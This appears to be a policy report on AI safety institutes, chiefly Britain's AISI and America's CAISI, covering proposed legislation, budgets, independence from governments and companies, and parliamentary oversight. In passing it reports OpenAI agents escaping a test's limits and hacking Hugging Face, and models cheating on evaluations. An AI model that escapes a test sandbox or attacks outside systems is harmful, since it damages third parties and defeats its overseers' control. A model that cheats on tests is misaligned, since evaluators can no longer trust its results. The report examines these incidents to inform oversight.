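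Once in office, ministers agreed with the Commons science committee that AI needed its own legislation. They promised to consult shortly on binding rules and to give AISI a statutory footing (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). Within about a year of the election, Computing described the AI bill as "properly in the background". In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that AISI needed no further statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*).

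In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, wrote to Narayan to ask what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Ministers committed to very little that autumn. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as unable to agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address. On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to legislate "wherever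 necessary" but gave no example of where legislation was needed.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but found that goodwill alone is not enough. Under the voluntary system, a developer can keep a new model from AISI until its release, stay silent about an incident, or carry on regardless when AISI disputes its view that a model is safe. The committee argued that growth depends on regulation because people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust.

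Its list of ten gaps starts with the lack of agreed risk thresholds, without which nobody could say when to use the other powers. Four more gaps concern what the state can find out. It has no statutory power to obtain models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no right to evidence of safety before release, and no compulsory incident reporting.

The committee also found too little control over how companies train models, contain them and use them internally before release. It found no power to restrict or halt deployment, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases, a particular problem with open-weight models. The remaining gaps are weak liability and redress when AI harms people, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

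To close them, the committee suggested that Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. The duty to prevent harm would change AISI's position most, even if Parliament gave it no powers, because an AISI warning that a developer ignored could become evidence that the developer had broken the law.

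Governments normally reply to a Commons committee within two months, which gives ministers until mid-January 2027. No formal reply had appeared by early December, but the Prime Minister and the Business Secretary had both spoken on the subject. On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement with four "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) offers companies AISI's help evaluating their models and asks them to be transparent, but it mentions no law that would require either.

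On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called on developers to let independent researchers test models before release, and warned that "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She compared such testing to safety assessment in aviation and medicine. In both industries, a company that fails the assessment cannot put its product on the market, but failing AISI's tests does not stop a developer from releasing a model.

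Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected a testing law the next day, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that a British law would do little to slow the American and Chinese companies that build the frontier models, and that it might leave Britain without access to the technology it needs for its own defence (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). The government would rather seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027, although Burnham has kept open the possibility of acting at home before those talks end.

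Reynolds has a point about leverage, and the committee accepts that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. But he was answering a proposal to slow AI development, and a testing requirement can be much more modest. If AISI needed two weeks with each model, a company would have to choose between a two-week delay and losing the British market, and most would probably wait. The EU already imposes heavier duties and has a larger market, so companies' behaviour there will give ministers better evidence than they have now. An international agreement would be preferable to British or EU rules, but the states where frontier models are built would have to join it.

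### Whether the evaluator should also be the regulator

A government that decided to legislate would still have to choose who should hold the powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from September 2024, argues against giving them to AISI, because becoming a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The paper recommends making AISI an independent arm's-length body that would advance the science of testing, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers' safety practices. It also favours a narrow, flexible bill on frontier safety.

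A developer knows more than any outsider about its model's weaknesses. According to the argument from trust, it will tell more to testers who cannot punish it, so they will find more flaws that the developer can fix before release. If the testers could impose fines, the developer's lawyers would join the meetings and its engineers would answer only the questions they were asked.

The testing might also suffer. A finding that leads to a fine has to survive an appeal, and the results of frontier testing are easy to dispute. A model's score depends partly on the software that testers build around it, so a company could argue that the score reflects the testers' skill rather than its model. A regulator's staff may therefore prefer older, established methods, which are the first to become inadequate for new models.

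ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, proposes that AISI also become an independent regulator with authority to oversee frontier developers and enforce safety standards. Its draft *UK ASI Security Bill* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) defines several dangerous capabilities, including breaking into computer systems independently and manipulating people. AISI already studies both, so a separate regulator would have to duplicate its skills or borrow them.

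Ministers have promised AISI a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, which falls far short of giving it power over them. ControlAI describes this as a promise to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one.

The best argument for combining the roles is that an institute's findings may change nothing if it has no power to act on them. Suppose AISI finds, three days before a new model's planned release, that its specialists can defeat the model's biological safeguards in ten minutes. AISI can explain the danger and a minister can call the chief executive, but the company can still release the model if it considers the risk tolerable. The public doesn't know how often something like this has happened. Companies fix many of the flaws that AISI reports, but these may be the ones that are cheap to fix.

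Supporters of a regulator also doubt that voluntary arrangements produce much candour. OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach even though the Australian institute had no power to punish anyone, so fear of its evaluators does not explain the delay. Regulators in other industries can punish companies and still get candid information from them. Bank supervisors, for example, routinely see confidential information about the weaknesses of banks they can fine, partly because the law obliges the banks to provide it and the supervisors to protect it.

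Another reason for separation does not depend on candour. A regulator that has allowed a model onto the market has an interest in believing it decided correctly, and its own testers are badly placed to contradict it. In the 1970s the US Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, from the Department of Transportation so that investigators could criticise the department's regulators. The board cannot compel anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the department must answer them in writing within 90 days. Liu makes the same kind of complaint about the NSA under the American framework.

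However, formally separating testing from enforcement may not preserve developers' trust. A developer that knows the Australian institute's assessments can lead to penalties from another body will presumably be as guarded with the assessors as it would be with the regulator. The American AI Security and Innovation Act would avoid this problem by banning the use of voluntary test results in regulation, but regulators could not then use what those tests reveal. Every design gives up either some of developers' candour or some use of the testers' findings.

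Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, have proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. It would hold companies to broad aims and judge whether their methods met those aims. This approach suits AI because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, but the regulator would still need evidence about each model.

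The power to obtain a model and the power to stop its release can belong to different bodies. Parliament could require developers to give AISI access for a fixed period before release and leave any decision to restrict a model to a regulator or minister, who would have to respond to AISI's findings within a set time. Companies would probably volunteer less than they do now, and the law would not settle a dispute with Washington. But AISI would no longer depend on a company's goodwill for access to its next model. It would also be clear that AISI had to answer for the quality of its test and the regulator or minister for the decision to allow the release.

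## Budgets and staff compared

A legal right to test frontier models would be of little use to an institute without the staff and computers to do it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66m a year and has more than 100 technical staff. The American centre, CAISI, had about $15m in the year to September 2026. Transformer reported that summer that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Comparisons with other countries are less certain, because governments announce sums that cover different periods and pay for different things.

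### Turning a headline into a yearly figure

The largest British figure is £240m, which DSIT (2026), then AISI's parent department, gave in its annual report and accounts as AISI's share of a research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That averages £60m a year, or about $80m. The exchange rate, about $1.34 to the pound, comes from an October 2026 article in Hürriyet Daily News. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120m to $161m. AISI's yearly average is a little over five times CAISSI's yearly $15m. Comparing the whole £240m with that $15m would give a ratio of more than twenty, because the British figure covers four years.

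The yearly figure is also a cut. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum explaining changes to the department's budget during the year, puts AISI's research spending for 2025–26 at £69m, up from an initial £66m. DSIT described the £240m as "continued investment", but it averages £60m a year over the next four years, 13% less than in 2025–26 even before inflation.

That cut may not happen, because on 24 October 2026 the government promised AISI an "additional £120 million" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It did not say how many years the money would cover. If it covers the same four years as the £240m, AISI will have an average of £90m a year. If it covers only the three years from April 2027, AISI will have about £100m in each of those years. Over a longer period, the annual increase would be smaller.

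Adding up announcements can also lead to double counting, because the same money can appear in several of them. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* counts the £240m within £2bn for the government's AI action plan. The £240m is also part of DSIT's £58.5bn research budget, which is part of £86bn for all public research. The October announcement listed £415m under "AI Security", of which £120m was for AISI and the rest was for biosecurity and cyber defence.

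Summaries can also understate funding. In 2024 CFG listed AISI's funding as "£100 million secured until 2030", which sounds like less than £20m a year. Further down, CFG explained that the £100m was an initial investment and that the government had separately committed to maintain AISI's yearly funding until 2030.

DSIT's memorandum records no research spending by AISI in 2024–25, on the grounds that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". But AISI had been open since November 2023, and its earlier costs were probably under another budget heading. The apparent rise from nothing to £69m is therefore a poor measure of how fast it grew.

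### The American figures and the table

Congress gave CAISI up to $10m for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also counts $5m from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. That $5m is half of a $10m loan that covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2026 ended in September. If Congress repeated the $10m and nothing replaced the loan, the centre would have a third less money than in fiscal 2026.

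The White House asked for $27m for fiscal 2027, made up of an $11m base and $16m for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The House's AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise only $20m a year. Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise this to $100m but withdrew it, Roll Call reported. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's funding ceiling, which was then $20m.

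The Australian sum in the table comes from the blog hey.paris, and the European, Canadian and Singaporean sums come from CFG's 2024 survey. The US dollar equivalents of sums in euros, Canadian dollars and Australian dollars use rounded exchange rates from the year of each announcement. "Not checked" means a figure may well be public.

| Institute | Sum and period | Per year, local currency | Per year, US dollars | Staff | Source |
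|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2025–26 | £69m for one year | £69m | $92m | Over 100 technical; total unknown | DSIT; DSIT |
| United Kingdom, planned | £240m for 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60m | $80m | Unknown | DSIT |
| United Kingdom, extra | £120m, period not given | Unknown | Unknown ($161m in total) | Unknown | HM Treasury; Hürriyet Daily News |
| United States, fiscal 2026 | $10m, plus half of a two-year $10m loan | $15m | $15m | Under a third of AISI's | Institute for Progress; Transformer |
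| United States, requested | $27m for fiscal 2027 | $27m | $27m | Unknown | Institute for Progress |
| United States, House bill | $20m a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20m | $20m | Unknown | Roll Call |
| United States, Great American AI Act draft | $100m, period not given | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Transformer |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m to set up | Unknown | Unknown (about $50m in total) | Not checked | CFG |
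| Canada | C$50m for 2024 to 2029 | C$10m | About $7m | Not checked | CFG |
| Australia | A$29.9m, period not given | Unknown | Unknown (about $19m in total) | Unknown | hey.paris |
| Singapore | S$50m set-up grant, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown ($37m in total) | Not checked | CFG |
| Japan | Unclear in 2024; later figures not checked | Unknown | Unknown | Not checked | CFG |
| France | Unclear in 2024, before INESIA began; later figures not checked | Unknown | Unknown | Not checked | CFG |
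| South Korea | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |
| India | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |

### Why the sums pay for different things

Some of these sums pay for a testing team and others for something much broader. The broadest covers a whole department, DSIT, which spent £15.5bn in 2025–26. AISI's planned £69m would be less than half of 1% of that. Most of the department's money went to UK Research and Innovation, which funds universities and companies, so the total doesn't measure Britain's capacity to test AI.

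Part of the Canadian institute's C$10m a year goes through CIFAR to outside scientists studying questions that may take years to answer, so not all of it pays for people who could test a new model at short notice. AISI also awards grants, and says it can mobilise more than £15m, but it has its own testers as well. Singapore's S$50m went to the Digital Trust Centre two years before the government designated the centre as the country's institute.

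The AI Office's €46.5m is not directly comparable with AISI's budget, because the office supervises companies under the EU AI Act as well as evaluating models. Supervision requires lawyers and officials who check companies' documents, and AISI needs few such staff. A fair comparison would use only the money each body spends on evaluation, but none of the published totals lists that spending separately.

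In-kind support also distorts budget comparisons. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5bn. Other researchers use them too, so the £1.5bn should not be added to AISI's budget, but the budget alone understates what AISI can do. An institute that rents all its computing power needs more cash to run the same tests.

### What the American centre's tasks would cost

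The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84m a year to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it, while a limited version of the centre would cost $26m. It took the centre's tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Secretary's announcement of the centre, estimated the staff and other resources each would need, and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as AISI.

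Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6m of the $84m, and running evaluations and monitoring the field would cost $13.7m. Another $10.2m would go to sharing findings, working on international standards and coordinating with industry, and $3.5m to bringing experts into government. The remaining $32m would pay for management, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing.

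For $26m, the centre could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, including tests of whether they help with weapons and cyber attacks. It would have little capacity to guide intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects and could meet with outsiders only twice a year. The White House's $27m request is close to the budget for this limited version, and the House bill's $20m is below it. Officials prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a jump in hacking ability.

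The Institute for Progress is campaigning for a larger budget for the centre, and its $84m estimate depends on which tasks count as assigned. The Action Plan recommends these tasks but does not legally require them. Still, Obernolte gave a similar figure, telling a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre would probably need close to $100m a year. His draft Great American AI Act would authorise that amount, but it would also have the centre license and oversee private auditors, which the $84m does not cover.

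The Institute for Progress's estimate seems optimistic in assuming that evaluations, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, freeing their developers for other work. By the spring of 2026 Mythos Preview was solving all of AISI's longest hacking tasks, and AISI had to build harder ones. If the same happens in other subjects, the $24.6m for development will be a permanent cost.

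### What money decides in practice

Most of an institute's money goes on people. The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and a full cost of about $350,000 per person including other operating costs. It adds 10% for overheads, then 10% of the new total for contracts and 8% for computing. At these rates, $84m would pay for roughly 185 people and $26m for about 57. The $15m for fiscal 2026 would pay for about 33, which fits Transformer's report that AISI has more than three times the centre's staff.

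Even the top of the federal pay scale is low for this work. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the July hearing that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to recruit them for limited "tours of duty" in government. The Institute for Progress says senior researchers and team leaders will need salaries above the ordinary scale, which NIST can pay under special rules. A larger budget would cover these salaries, but the House bill would still cap the number of technical experts on special terms.

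Computing takes a smaller share, which on the same percentages would be a little under $6m of the $84m. A single test can be cheap to run. At the median cost per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attacks on Zero Energy came to about $2,000 in total. Staff time costs more, because staff have to build the test, elicit the model's best performance and check for cheating.

Money limits both how thoroughly an institute can test and how many models it can cover. AISI has tested more than 30 models since it opened, but the cost of a test can't be worked out from its total budget because the same staff also build tools and do research. A small institute could run an existing set of questions on dozens of models and still be unable to tell whether a poor score reflected a weak model or weak elicitation. The Australian institute, with A$29.9m, must choose between testing more models and testing them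 more thoroughly. Its job advertisements, quoted by hey.paris, covered weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, influence on public opinion and broader systemic risks. It will probably have to rely on other institutes' tests for some of these.

### Who approves the money

In the United States, Congress's 2026 appropriation set aside "up to" $10m for the centre, so it could receive less. NIST's leaders also have some freedom to move money. The Institute for Progress points to the agency's research account of about $1.1bn, roughly 70% of which it considers flexible, and to a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. Officials could use these to strengthen the centre without waiting for Congress, but lawmakers would then have less say over its size.

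AISI has several times as much money, yet the British Parliament has less direct control over it. MPs approve the department's spending under broad headings, and because AISI has no heading of its own, they cannot vote on its budget separately. DSIT's memorandum places AI under support for the digital, broadcasting and media sectors, alongside broadband and the regulator Ofcom. The £69m appears only in a table of research spending that the department supplied at the Commons science committee's request, with a warning that the figures were not firm commitments. In the accounts, the table of main spending areas has a row for the Met Office but not for AISI.

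Ministers' decision to close DSIT makes the funding harder to track, because another department will have to take over the budget and the reporting.

The European Parliament and the member states approve the EU's budget, but the Commission found the AI Office's first €46.5m by moving money from existing programmes. Canada's C$50m was part of the 2024 federal budget, which went before parliament. Australia's parliament approves funding for the industry department, which runs the institute as one of its branches. In Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore, public money reaches the institute through a ministry or host organisation, so a legislature may see only the larger body's total. France's INESIA is probably the hardest to trace, because its money is spread across its four members' budgets.

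## Independence from governments and from AI companies

A ministry that funds an institute can tell it what to do, and a company that supplies it with models can stop supplying them, so an institute needs some independence from both. In 2026 the American centre lost much of its independence from the White House, and a dispute over the chair of a British research agency tested how the UK government handles conflicts of interest.

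### Choosing tests, reaching findings and reporting them

An institute can be independent in one part of its work and not in another. Ministers have a good claim to influence what it tests, since it spends public money and voters can remove ministers from office. Kyle used that influence openly when he told the Commons science committee in 2025 that AISI would focus on risks with security implications, and MPs could object. Companies also influence what an institute tests when they decide which models to provide.

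Winning an election gives ministers no authority over an institute's findings, because whether a model can break into a network is a question of fact. Few officials would order a scientist to change a score, but pressure can affect smaller judgements, such as how long to spend on elicitation or whether a result is solid enough to count. A team that expects trouble over a bad result may decide to spend another month checking it.

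Testers who are free to reach their own findings may still need permission to publish them or to warn another department. If an institute publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the test went well or badly, so whoever controls reporting can also hide interference with the findings.

An institute's independence can conflict with its accountability. If it is close to ministers, they can demand explanations from its head and dismiss her, but they may also tell her what to say. If nobody can instruct her, she may speak freely but also do the job badly without consequences. Governments can ease this conflict by setting the institute's priorities in public, leaving the findings to its staff and making its head defend those findings to a forum that the minister does not control. Closeness to ministers does not guarantee such a forum. In September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026)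 complained to AISI's director that it had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting.

### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead what is now CAISSI, then dropped him within days. An Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November says the department hired and then fired him. The department said it selected someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic.

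The department's reason for dropping Burns matters more than whether he had formally started. If officials feared that he would favour his old employer, they could have kept him away from its models. But if they objected to the company itself, they were applying a political test to a technical job. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce spokesperson told The Daily Signal that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as the centre's acting director (*SCOOP*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

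Control over the centre was meanwhile moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information on 12 October. About six months earlier, according to that report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a wish to have the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI.

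The Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former government officials who said the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They knew of ongoing conversations, so the arrangement may not have been final. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

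An informal reporting line is worse for accountability than a formal one. Officially, the acting director reports to the Commerce Secretary, whom Congress can question. But if the White House gives the instructions, the secretary can say, perhaps truthfully, that they were not his. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and they now have less chance of finding out who made that decision.

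Critics of the arrangement worried that the executive branch could politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others replied that working closer to the President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

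This reply has some merit. While the centre worked at a distance from the White House, its research seems to have had little effect on the decision about Anthropic's most capable models. Testers who report to Kratsios at least have a reader with influence, though more money for the centre would still depend mostly on Congress. But Kratsios and Cairncross also have policies to defend. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. The centre's staff now report to the White House, which would be embarrassed if they found that a company was policing itself badly.

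Nobody has publicly shown that an official changed one of CAISI's findings. The Associated Press calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but no law required that independence, which depended on the restraint of successive officials.

### AISI and the arm's-length proposal

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no more legal independence than CAISSI, and it too works close to the head of government. In September 2026, the House of Commons science committee addressed Kanishka Narayan as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the letter that the institute sent directly to the Prime Minister.

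The closest link between AISI and the government was Jade Leung, who until the end of September was both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office credited her with supporting work on national security and economic growth, and Narayan thanked her for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. The arrangement gave AISI's scientists a colleague at the centre of government, but it also meant that one of the people responsible for testing the technology was helping to promote it. Leung is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Prime Minister could separate the two roles by choosing her successor as adviser from outside AISI.

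Ministers fund an arm's-length body and set its broad aims, but its own leaders run it from day to day. The Tony Blair Institute proposed in 2024 that Parliament give AISI this status by statute, with "operational freedom and limited political control". Under the proposal, AISI would also have a mandate to share relevant information with regulators and the public, within limits that protect trade secrets, and would disclose more about its funding and spending.

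The paper's model is the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data in England. The guardian has statutory independence from the health department and produces only guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office can enforce the rules. The paper cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier British advisory body, as a warning. The centre was supposed to become independent but never did, which the paper says made it less effective. AISI has so far followed the same course. Ministers promised in November 2024 to make it independent but had not done so two years later.

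Arm's-length status would probably most strengthen AISI's independence in reporting, particularly if the statute required the director to publish results and protected her from dismissal for doing so. AISI would gain less independence in choosing tests, because ministers would still set its budget and broad remit. It might also lose influence, because a Prime Minister can ignore a letter from an outside body more easily than advice from someone inside government.

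One of the paper's arguments is that AISI needs freedom from ministers to preserve a "collaborative and productive relationship with industry". Developers may well speak more openly to scientists who do not work for a politician. But if AISI is independent in order to protect that relationship, its leaders will have a reason to avoid findings that strain it, which would make AISI less independent of companies.

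### Universities and research agencies as hosts

A university host, such as Singapore's, seems to offer more protection. Academics are expected to publish and to criticise one another's methods, so a minister who wanted to change a result would have to persuade people whose reputations depend on defending it. The government still pays, though, and it can decline to renew a grant without giving a scientific reason. Universities also seek research money from technology companies, so an institute based at one may have closer ties to AI developers.

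The South Korean and Japanese institutes are part of larger public bodies, so there is a layer of management between the testers and the minister, which should make casual interference harder. Outside scientists do part of the Canadian institute's research, and they take no day-to-day direction from a minister.

All of these hosts would face the need for secrecy that the UK government gave as a reason for a state institute. University researchers can study bias or reliability in the open, but they may need clearances and classified material to test what information about weapons a model can provide. Officials would then decide who could do the work and what they could publish.

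### What institutes owe to companies

Companies' most direct hold over AISI is that it relies on them for early access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers. More work on open-weight models, which AISI can test without permission, would help.

AISI's published record does not suggest that this dependence has made it reluctant to criticize AI companies. It has reported weak safeguards and cheating in leading companies' models, although its *Trends Report* did not name the systems, which spared the companies an unflattering comparison.

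Joint research creates a less visible kind of dependence. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research memorandum. Such projects let government scientists study systems they could not afford to build, but working alongside a company's engineers may make them more reluctant to publish findings that embarrass the company. Ministers also have ties to AI companies. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services around the time AISI changed its name. A government that hopes to use a company's product has a reason to want that product to test well.

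Companies also pay for some research directly. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched in 2025 for outside research on keeping AI systems under control. The money goes to outside researchers, so it does not pay for AISI's tests of either company's models. The Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to testing and monitoring too, as many regulated sectors have them. The form of payment matters because a company can stop making voluntary contributions, whereas a bank that dislikes a decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority must still pay its compulsory fees.

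In the United States, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The centre badly needs both, and the company may simply want competent testers. The centre would still be better off if its budget did not depend on lobbying by a company whose models it examines.

### Staff who move between institutes and companies

Most people who have built frontier models did so at a handful of companies. An institute that refused to hire them would have testers who knew much less than those companies' engineers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

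Staff who join an institute from an AI company are usually expected to declare their interests, sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer. Moves from an institute to a company are harder to police, because a tester may soften a report to please a company she hopes to join, long before anyone knows of her plans. British civil servants may need permission to take a job with a company they have dealt with, and the government can make them wait before starting, but these rules apply only when someone is about to leave.

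### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

In 2026, the British government handled one such conflict at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which uses public money to fund high-risk science in fields from neurotechnology to climate. ARIA is not an AI safety institute and does not test frontier models for the government. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and had written the government's plan for making more use of it.

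Officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to take a job at Anthropic. Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, later wrote to the Commons science committee that officials had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed on measures that would let Clifford keep both posts. He would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop the company from gaining an advantage from information he obtained at ARIA. The department's most senior civil servant approved the arrangement.

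The public learned on 2 September that Clifford had become Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan that the two roles created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, and whether any conflict could be too serious to manage through recusal from particular decisions.

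On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA, saying that he did not want the new job to distract from the agency's work. According to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026), the Guardian reported instead that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The resignation alone did not satisfy Onwurah, who said that "questions remain" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

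McDonald let Clifford stay as chair under stricter terms until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during those two months, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to withdraw from discussions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. McDonald had confidence in these terms, but in his letter he did not name any circumstances in which recusal would be insufficient.

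The officials had followed a procedure, but the resulting arrangement collapsed within days of becoming public. Recusal suits occasional conflicts, and it cannot make people forget what they have learned. Onwurah pointed out that much of ARIA's research is related to AI or uses it, so its chair would have had to step aside repeatedly.

Both weaknesses would be worse at AISI. Its leaders may know about the unreleased models of several competing companies, and nearly everything it does affects either Anthropic or one of Anthropic's rivals. Banning its most senior staff from also working for a developer would be safer than any set of recusals. McDonald has asked officials to look at stronger conflict-of-interest rules for his own department, so whether those rules would apply to AISI depends partly on where ministers put the institute.

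## How institutes answer to parliaments

Chi Onwurah had no power to remove Matt Clifford from ARIA, but he resigned two days after she wrote to the AI minister about his two jobs. Her letter of 4 September 2026 also asked what companies must report when their AI agents escape a test. Three months later, ministers had still not committed to a new reporting duty. Legislators often find it easier to make one person's position uncomfortable than to change how a government runs an institute. The route they use determines what they can find out and what they can do about it.

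### The routes and their limits

In a parliamentary system, the responsible minister answers to parliament for everything an institute does. The minister can read the institute's internal papers, and so can in principle explain almost anything. Parliament's strongest penalty is to bring down the government, which is far too severe for a badly run test, so in practice the worst a minister faces is usually political embarrassment. American cabinet members do not sit in Congress, which can question them but can remove them only by impeachment.

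Committee members can press a witness who avoids a question and compare witnesses' accounts. They can then publish a judgement, which ministers may reject. Wired-Gov reported that in May 2024 the Commons science committee called on the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release. American committees can also subpoena documents and testimony. Commons committees have formal powers to send for people and papers, but they usually invite officials, who by convention give evidence on behalf of their ministers. AISI's director therefore cannot easily tell a committee that a minister is wrong.

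Any member can table a written question, which works well for simple facts such as how many models an institute has tested. Written questions work badly for anything a minister would prefer not to discuss, because a member who gets a vague answer can only table another question. A vague answer has almost no consequences for the minister, although a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament is expected to resign.

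Legislators learn little about an institute from budget votes but can use them to put more pressure on it. Congress can cut CAISI's funding or attach conditions to it, whereas British MPs cannot vote separately on AISI's budget. Conditions are more useful than cuts, because losing staff will not help an institute improve poor testing.

Auditors can see papers that legislators rarely see. Britain's National Audit Office can examine whether a department spends its money economically and effectively, but not whether its policy is wise. The Commons Public Accounts Committee can then question the department's top civil servant about the findings. AISI's spending has been audited as part of its department's accounts, but that audit checks only whether officials spent and recorded the money properly. It would take a separate study to find out whether AISI chooses its tests sensibly or controls them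 well.

A reporting duty requires the executive to give an account even if nobody asks the right question. The American bills of 2026 would create one for CAISSI, but AISI has no founding act that could contain one. Confirmation lets legislators question candidates for leadership and extract promises before they take office. The US Senate confirms the director of NIST, but the Commerce Department chose and dropped the head of the centre on its own. In the UK, Commons committees question candidates for some public posts but cannot veto them. The Cabinet Office simply announced the appointment of AISI's vice-chair.

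### What British ministers have told Parliament

MPs have repeatedly asked about AISI's powers and methods and have learned little from the written answers. In July 2025 an MP asked Kyle, then technology secretary, whether he planned to give AISI statutory powers. A junior minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. In October an MP asked how compulsory testing before release would affect risks to the public. Narayan (2025) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI worked with developers voluntarily and had tested more than 30 models.

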